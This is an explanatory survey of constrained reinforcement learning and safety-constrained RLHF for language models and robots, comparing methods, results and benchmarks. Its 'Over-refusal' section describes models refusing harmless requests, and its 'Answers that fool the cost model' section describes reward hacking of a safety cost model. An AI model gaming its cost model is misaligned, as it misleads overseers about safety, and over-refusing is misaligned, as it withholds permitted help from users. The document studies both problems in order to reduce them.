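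To test the multiplier more directly, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

In theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well. The KL penalty gives each weight exactly one best policy, as the bonus for randomness did for the delivery robot. Safe RLHF's advantage therefore probably came from finding a better weight than any of the seven or from changing the weight during training, but the experiment doesn't show which.

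*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same λ update for models that take images as well as text.

### Harmless answers that pay for harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to the limit on average cost. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one answer is harmful. They call this safety compensation.

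The scale of the cost makes the problem worse. Lowering the harmless answer's cost from −10 to −15 reduces the average by 2.5, as does lowering the harmful answer's cost from +5 to 0. But the estimated probability of harm falls only from 0.005 per cent to almost zero for the harmless answer, compared with a fall from 99 to 50 per cent for the harmful one. The model can therefore meet the limit by making safe answers sound safer.

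Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers can't offset harmful ones. The average excess in the example is then 2.5, however safe the first answer is. RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on answers whose cost is zero or less, and uses PPO-Lagrangian's combined objective on the others, with the cost weighted by λ. After each batch, it raises λ in proportion to the average excess, up to a cap.

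λ can never fall, as in the similar method for controllers that must satisfy a constraint at every step. So a cost model that occasionally flags harmless answers will keep pushing λ towards its cap.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

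They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project judged answers to one set of prompts, and GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set:

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
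|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 units below zero, yet 23 per cent of its answers were unsafe. A stricter limit on the average would be a clumsy way to remove the unsafe answers. The Llama results are also a fairer comparison than the Alpaca-7B results, because Peng and colleagues trained all three Llama versions themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models released by other researchers, so different training settings may explain part of RePO's lead.

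Another objection is that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and a 2026 successor called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

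### Computing the multiplier before training

Updating λ during training can make it oscillate, and retraining a large language model for each new λ takes a lot of compute. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation with the optimistic updates described earlier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the oscillation by finding λ first and then training the model once.

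They can do this because the KL penalty gives the best policy for any λ a known form. It gives answer y to a prompt a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp((r − λc)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, r and c are the answer's reward and cost, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a blunt answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, or a careful one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy gives the blunt answer 73 per cent of the time, and the average cost is 1.92. At λ ≈ 0.52 the share falls to 25 per cent, and the average cost is exactly 0. Nothing else ties with this policy, so training with that fixed λ leads to the right one. (The limit of 0 still permits a harmful answer one time in four, which is compensation again.)

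With many prompts, the right λ is the one that minimises the dual function,

D(λ) = β E[ln E₀[exp((r − λ(c − d))/β)]],

where the outer average is over prompts and the inner one over the original model's answers. Estimating D requires no training. Huang and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and found λ by gradient descent. They can reuse the same scores to find λ for a different limit.

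They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, much like training a classifier, without reinforcement learning. The combined score r − λc determined which answer in each pair the model should prefer. λ stays fixed, so it can't oscillate with the cost.

For eight safety targets, the predicted improvement in the safety score was close to the improvement the fine-tuned models achieved. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of all those tested, including the released Safe RLHF model.

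The calculation depends on the original model's answers including the kinds of answers the trained model will give. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few of the 128 answers may determine the estimate for a prompt. If the original model almost never gives a good, safe answer to some prompt, the sample may not contain one.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

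### Putting the penalty into preference training

Other methods build the penalty into DPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) relabels pairs of answers according to r − λc, which still requires reward and cost models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also keeps the multiplier and the limit on average cost.

SafeDPO, published in 2026, needs neither a cost model nor a multiplier. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe how it uses pairs that people have ranked for helpfulness and labelled for safety. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. For each pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, it then minimises

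−log σ(u − C),

where C is now a fixed safety margin. The quantity u measures how much training has shifted the model towards the safe answer and away from the unsafe one. Ordinary DPO has C = 0, and its pull on a pair weakens as soon as u rises above zero. With a margin, the pull stays strong until u approaches C.

Nguyen and colleagues show that this margin follows from subtracting a penalty of C from the reward of every unsafe answer. As C grows without bound, the best policy never gives an unsafe answer, so the method aims to enforce a limit on each answer and avoids compensation. But the designer can no longer set a cost limit and has to choose the penalty by hand, as with the robot's fixed penalties. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes a fixed penalty. Dropping pairs has a drawback too, because it removes from training any prompt that has only unsafe answers in the data.

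Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) is a family of losses that includes SafeDPO. SafeDPO caps how strongly a pair of answers can influence training, whereas in the version of BSO that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, that influence keeps growing the further the model is from preferring the safe answer. They trained Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project. On both models, BSO scored higher for helpfulness and gave a larger share of harmless answers than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, though its advantage was smaller on the larger model.

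These methods are simpler to run than Safe RLHF, but they aren't stable at every setting. On the Qwen model, BSO worked best when the setting that controls how steeply its pull increases was 0.2, and both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed at 0.6 and above. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training with DPO overfits severely, and attributes this to the model learning the preferred and rejected answers in a pair unequally well.

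### Over-refusal

A language model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. This is over-caution in its most visible form, and an ordinary multiplier can cause it even if the cost model classifies every answer correctly. Suppose λ = 1 and the two possible answers have these scores:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost | Reward − λ × max(cost, 0) |
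|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful explanation | 3 | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| Refusal | −2 | −10 | 8 | −2 |

Both answers are harmless, but the ordinary penalty favours the refusal because its cost is further below zero. If the model refused everything, the average cost would fall below the limit and λ would drop. But all prompts share one λ, so harmful answers to other prompts can keep it high.

RePO's penalty gives no bonus for extra harmlessness, so it favours the explanation. A false alarm can still reverse this. If the cost model wrongly gives the explanation a cost of +1, the refusal scores higher once λ exceeds 5, and RePO never lowers λ.

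As a language model becomes safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers that the cost model flags. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 86 per cent of test answers correctly. If its error rate is the same for harmful and harmless answers, and 2.45 per cent of answers are harmful, then about 87 per cent of the answers it flags are harmless.

Peng and colleagues' results for Safe RLHF fit the definition of over-caution. The method lowered the average helpfulness score on both models while their average costs were far below zero. RePO's models were safer and more helpful than before training. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar loss of helpfulness with a fixed penalty. On the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 gave the best balance, while penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without making the answers more harmless.

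Helpfulness scores measure unnecessary refusals only indirectly, because an average can fall if the model refuses more often or if it writes worse answers. A direct test gives the model harmless requests that sound dangerous and counts the refusals.

### Answers that fool the cost model

A language model can also learn to write answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, much as a robot's policy exploits errors in its cost model. This is a form of reward hacking, raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Peng and colleagues warn that training can produce meaningless text that the reward and cost models score highly. They scale down the two parts of the objective to make this less likely.

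Their results allow a rough check for more subtle exploitation. Before safety training, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers rated safe was 20 percentage points higher with the cost model than with GPT-4. This gap grew to 39 points after Safe RLHF and to 24 after RePO. For Llama3.2-3B, it grew from 20 points to 31 with Safe RLHF and to 23 with RePO. One would expect the gap to widen if the models had partly learned to score well on the cost model without becoming correspondingly safer.

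But the two judges rated answers to mostly different prompts, and the size of a gap between percentages can depend on how high the percentages are. SACPO's gap on Llama3.2-3B was 29 points, although it trains on preference pairs instead of maximising the cost model's score. GPT-4 also rated far more answers safe after Safe RLHF than before, so at least part of the improvement was real.

The strongest evidence against large-scale exploitation of the cost model in Safe RLHF is the harmful share of 2.45 per cent, because people judged those answers. Safe RLHF also collected new labels in every round, so the cost model could learn from harmful answers it had wrongly scored as safe. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't search for answers that a cost model wrongly scores as safe, but it also doesn't let people label new kinds of harmful answers that appear during training.

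Much of the later research relies on cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Peng and colleagues used one for both training and testing, as did Huang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues used another for testing. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its cost signal from one of them. If these cost models all miss the same kind of harm, it could go unnoticed in all of this work.

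### What developers have disclosed

Dai and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper from Anthropic describe using safety prompts from red-teaming during RLHF. They cited Meta's Llama 2 as a case where developers use separate models for different qualities and must adjust the weighting between them by hand. None of these methods uses a cost limit with a learned multiplier, though these accounts don't cover what the companies have done since or have not published. The experiments by Dai, Peng, Huang, Nguyen and their colleagues all used openly available models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

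## Choosing the limit, testing the policy and deciding on another method

Every method described so far takes the cost limit d as given, but the choice of d can matter more than the choice of method. When Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated robot to drive to goals among hazards, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut its return from 22.8 to 6.6. On a task where the robot drives in circles, the same change made no clear difference.

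### Reading the curve of reward against cost

Spoor and colleagues measured the return available at each level of cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They ran each setting with 10 random seeds (starting points for a run's random numbers) because two runs with identical settings can end very differently.

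The slope of the resulting curve is the extra return per unit of extra harm. On the circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. A limit of 100 would therefore permit five times as much harm as a limit of 20 for little extra return. On a button-pressing task, the slope is about the same everywhere, so the curve gives no reason to choose any particular limit.

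For Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again. The best achievable curve can't have this shape, because mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would earn more than the policies in between. Either training found poor policies in the middle, or noise distorted the curve.

If a regulator or a customer sets the limit, the curve shows how much meeting it reduces the reward. If the designer is free to choose, the lower end of a flat stretch is a sensible choice. On a steep stretch, somebody has to decide whether the extra reward is worth the extra harm.

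For the robot with two routes, trying many fixed multipliers would produce only two points, the detour and the shortcut. The designer has to join them with a straight line, and the robot can reach the points along it by mixing the two routes. Tracing a curve this way also takes a lot of computing time. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task, and each run took about 23 hours on one processor core. Many of the policies also exceed any sensible limit, so the runs should be done in simulation.

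A single training run without any limit is an easy first check of whether the policy would stay within the limit anyway. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks with three difficulty levels each, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit, ended within it on two tasks at the easiest level. Meeting the limit on those two tasks at that level therefore doesn't show that a method can enforce it.

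### Different limits, different winners

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting λ at two limits per task: a fixed value taken from the curve, ordinary dual ascent and PID control. Together with the curves, this took 2,480 runs. These are the navigation results, as return and then cost:

| Task and limit | Fixed λ | Ordinary multiplier | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
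| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button, 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The ordinary multiplier earned the most reward within the limit on three of the four tasks when the limit was 10, and PID control did the same when it was 25. Testing only one of these limits could have made either method look best, depending on the limit chosen. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary multiplier was best seven times, PID control six times and the fixed value twice. In the remaining combination, Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by only about half a unit.

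PID control exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases, compared with 4 for the ordinary multiplier. On Goal with a limit of 10, its cost was 27.5. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, a very weak one with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The proportional term adds less than 0.002 to λ when the cost is 17 units too high. If λ started at 1, the cost would have to average 21 units above the limit over all 1,750 updates for λ to reach 4.67, the best fixed value for this task and limit. The controller was probably still raising λ when training stopped, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned one would perform.

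The fixed multiplier also left the cost far from the limit in some cases. The cost was 4.8 against a limit of 25 on Circle, and 506 against a limit of 400 for Ant, a four-legged runner. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the smoothing of the curves. A fixed multiplier can't correct them because it doesn't change with the measured cost.

### What to report

The average cost can be below the limit even when many runs exceed it. On Button with a limit of 25, PID control had an average cost of 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half the runs exceeded the limit. A company deploys the policy from a single run, so a report should list the final cost of every run. With the same spread, the average would have to be about 11 to keep 95 per cent of runs below 25. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train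 with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Results from too few runs can also be misleading. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of their easiest tasks and calculated the margin of error for smaller numbers of runs. The margin was about 90 per cent of the average with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

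The final cost also leaves out the harm done during training. Like Stooke and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues measure this harm by how far the cost exceeds the limit, but they average the excess across training and divide it by the limit. If a robot takes the shortcut for the first tenth of training, exceeding its limit of 0.05 by 0.15, and then stays within the limit, the result is 0.1 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 0.3.

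They applied this measure to four methods. When a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. PID control had a smaller total excess than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded the limit. This result, from researchers who didn't invent the method, supports the claim that PID control reduces overshoot. For a real robot, the report should also count the actual failures, since the agent's exploratory actions can be riskier than the policy it would use in a test.

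Testing a method at several limits shows whether it works only at the one its designers tuned it for. Tomilin and colleagues found that, with PPO-Lagrangian, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Some papers, such as *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), also report the share of episodes that break the constraint.

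If the agent learned its cost from people, the designer also needs new labels for the final policy's behaviour. The learned cost isn't enough to test the policy, because training has already adjusted the policy until its learned cost reached the limit. In the robot experiments, for example, the plain comparison model's policies were close to the limit on the learned cost but exceeded the limit on the true cost.

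Results also depend on the software. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compares versions of the same algorithms from different code libraries. For Constrained Policy Optimization, the ratio of reward to cost was 0.56 in the benchmark's own library and 0.27 and 0.17 in two others. Ordinary PPO settings can have an even larger effect. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 on a pushing task, the reward of three safe methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The three methods had trailed a competitor and now beat it, although they still handled the constraint in the same way.

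### How many clean episodes are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n episodes without a failure, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p for which this chance is below 0.05. The largest p we can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean episodes needed |
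|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 |

A good policy can easily fail this test. A robot that always takes the detour fails on 2 per cent of trips, within its limit of 0.05, but has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 60 trips without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures and still show a rate below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. With 234 trips, it can allow up to 6, and the same robot would pass about 80 per cent of the time.

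A policy exactly at the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing either test, and dual ascent pushes the policy towards the limit. The designer should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one used in the test. With a training limit of 0.03, the delivery robot would take the shortcut on one trip in 18 and earn 6.22 instead of 6.67.

The calculation assumes that the policy no longer changes and that the test episodes resemble those in actual use. It also assumes that the designer didn't pick the policy because of its test result. If ten policies each fail in 5 per cent of episodes, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one completes 60 episodes without a failure. The bound also rises from 3/n to 3.75/n if people notice only four out of five failures.

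### Constrained Policy Optimization and barriers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each update looks for the change Δ in the policy's parameters that solves

maximise gᵀΔ, subject to J_C + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, so gᵀΔ and bᵀΔ are the predicted changes in return and cost. The matrix H measures how much Δ changes the policy's behaviour, and δ limits that change. Before accepting the update, CPO checks it against these predictions and shortens it if necessary.

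Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut on 10 per cent of trips and so fails at a rate of 0.038. CPO may raise this rate by 0.012, which lets the robot take the shortcut on one trip in six. The rate stops there without overshooting, and there is no accumulated λ to reduce. If the robot starts by taking the shortcut on half its trips, however, it fails at a rate of 0.11, and CPO has to cut this by 0.06 in a single update. If δ doesn't allow such a large change, the problem has no solution and CPO needs another rule for that update.

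This precision also depends on good estimates of the cost and its gradient, which are hard to get when failures are rare. *SteinGate* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training. In *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Heo and colleagues compared CPO with a version of SAC that adjusts λ by PI control. On a real wheeled robot, the two had almost the same cost, but CPO earned 13 per cent less reward. CPO is harder to program than PPO-Lagrangian, and these results give little reason to use it.

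Barrier methods add (1/μ) log(d − J_C) to the return. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy within it. With μ = 10, the delivery robot would fail on 4.55 per cent of trips and earn 6.57. A larger μ would bring it closer to the limit and to the best reward of 6.67. The barrier also gives a single best mixture of routes, which avoids the ties that a fixed multiplier produces at λ*.

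But the logarithm isn't defined above the limit, where an untrained policy often starts. Capping the penalty doesn't help, because the capped part is flat and gives the policy no direction back to safety. Zhang and colleagues' smoothed barrier replaces that part of the curve with a straight line. They report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs transferred successfully from simulation to a real four-legged robot.

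*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) combines a barrier with a learned model of the environment. Its method stayed within the limit throughout training on three navigation tasks, while CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. The paper tests its own method, but the result fits the theory. Barriers are most useful when the agent starts with a safe but mediocre policy and must stay safe while improving it.

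### Correcting actions or handing over control

A safety layer changes a dangerous action just before the agent carries it out. It uses a learned model that predicts the next step's cost as c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa, a linear function of the action a. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the layer replaces the action with the closest one whose predicted cost is within the threshold. Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 1, the predicted cost is −0.1 + 0.4 × speed, and the threshold is 0.1. The predicted cost of 0.3 is too high, so the layer reduces the speed to 0.5.

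The correction is quick to compute, but it looks only one step ahead, and a linear model can be badly wrong. Recovery RL looks further ahead by using a safety critic to decide when the recovery policy takes over from the task policy. However, *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recovery policy tends to be too cautious, and that the two policies can work against each other, which leaves the agent stuck at the edge of the safe region.

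They compared these methods with SAC-style Lagrangian training on six tasks, with a failure flag as the only cost signal. They also tested their own method, USL, which trains a policy with a fixed penalty and then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps, using the safety critic's gradient. The table gives the percentage of test steps that broke the constraint:

| Task | No limit | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | USL |
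|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Flying along a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Driving to a goal | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety layers and Recovery RL are comparatively ineffective. Their results support this on four tasks, but the Lagrangian method was the worst of the constrained methods under the speed limit, and Recovery RL was much safer when pushing a cube. (For that task, the published results for the safety layer and the Lagrangian method are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them may be a misprint.)

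USL was the safest method in the table on all six tasks, although Feasible Actor-Critic, which was also tested but is not in the table, did slightly better in traffic, at 0.7 per cent. But on the goal task, USL earned about half the return of the Lagrangian method, and it took five times as long to choose an action. The corrections also relied on the penalty. When the constraint was a speed limit, the policy broke it on 39 per cent of steps with the corrections alone and on 5 per cent with the penalty alone.

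### Action mapping

Action mapping needs a feasibility model, a program that checks whether an action is allowed. Theile and colleagues first train a network to generate allowed actions, spread as evenly as possible over everything the model permits. A second policy then learns which of these actions earn the most reward. It can switch between separate groups of allowed actions, such as those that pass an obstacle on the left and those that pass it on the right, more easily than an ordinary Gaussian policy can.

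On a simulated robot arm, action mapping learned much faster than Lagrangian PPO and ended with a higher reward, but it still produced some forbidden actions. Keeping the arm still instead of taking those actions removed every violation. This fix wouldn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. On the path-planning task where Lagrangian SAC learned nothing about collecting targets, action mapping did best, even though its feasibility model was only approximate. Each result comes from three training runs.

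The comparison favours action mapping, because its feasibility model already contains the positions of the obstacles, whereas the Lagrangian agents had to learn about danger from failures. Action mapping therefore doesn't solve the problem of an unknown cost. Theile and colleagues suggest learning the feasibility model in future work, but a learned model would have the same errors as a safety critic.

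### One policy for many limits

Lee and colleagues train a policy that takes λ as an input, like the policy by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. They draw a new λ at random for every training episode, so a single training run covers policies from very cautious to very reckless. In theory, a higher λ never leads to a higher expected cost, so after training the designer can find the λ for a given limit by repeatedly halving the range. The same training run also gives the whole curve of reward against cost.

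In four navigation tasks, the λ found this way kept the cost between 63 and 100 per cent of the limit. On one of them, PointButton, the policies were less safe and earned less reward than those from methods trained for a single limit. On the real wheeled robot, the policy had a cost of 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three other methods, and earned a similar reward. The results were weaker in simulation, where its cost in a crowded environment was 68.4, compared with 69.8 for the next safest method, and it earned the least reward.

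The search relies on the safety critic's estimates, so measuring the cost of a few values of λ in test episodes would be safer. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that unsafe policies often run even late in training, because low values of λ keep coming up.

### How the benchmarks compare the methods

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) to give researchers a common set of tasks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained formulation as the standard for the field and tested several algorithms. According to Spoor and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods already performed competitively in those tests.

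The *CRAX* results of 2026 are more recent, and Tomilin and colleagues weren't promoting a new algorithm. They trained each method ten times on all 24 versions of their tasks, with a limit of 25:

| Method | Versions within the limit | Versions with the highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
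| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 1 |
| PPO without a limit | 3 | 2 |

FOCOPS restricts how far each update may move the policy, as CPO does. P3O raises a penalty while the cost is too high. CRPO has no penalty and switches between improving reward and reducing cost. P3O got the highest reward most often, but it exceeded the cost limit by the most during training on nearly every task at the easiest level. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably but usually got less reward.

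None of the methods worked well with camera images, and on five of the eight tasks nothing the researchers tried learned useful behaviour from them, even without a limit. Requiring almost no harm is also still difficult. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a method for such hard constraints, no method came close to perfect safety on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both, while CPO was sometimes safer but got very little reward.

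PPO-Lagrangian is therefore a good default in simulation when the limit applies to the average cost. Other situations call for a different starting point:

| Available signal | Failures allowed in training | Kind of limit | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at every step | Many, in simulation | Average cost | PPO-Lagrangian, with a proportional term if it oscillates; FOCOPS or P3O if the reward is too low |
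| Cost at every step, but few steps available | Some | Average cost | SAC-Lagrangian with several cost critics, as in CAL |
| Cost at every step and a safe starting policy | Very few | Average cost | A barrier method |
| Failure flag and a safe place to practise | Many in practice, few afterwards | Chance of failure | SQRL |
| Failure flag and a stored set of failures | Few | Chance of failure | Recovery RL |
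| People's labels or comparisons | Many, in simulation | Average cost or share of unsafe episodes | A cost model with PPO-Lagrangian, tested on fresh labels |
| Labels for a language model's answers | Many, before release | Every answer | RePO, or preference training with safety labels |
| Cost that shows how bad each failure is | Many, in simulation | Worst episodes | SAC-Lagrangian with a quantile critic |
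| Cost at every step | Many, in simulation | Every state | ALaM |
| A program that checks actions | Few | Every action | Action mapping, with a safe replacement action if one exists |
| Cost at every step, with a limit that may change | Many, in simulation | Average cost | One policy that takes λ as an input |
| Any | None | Any | Training in simulation only, or a controller based on known dynamics |
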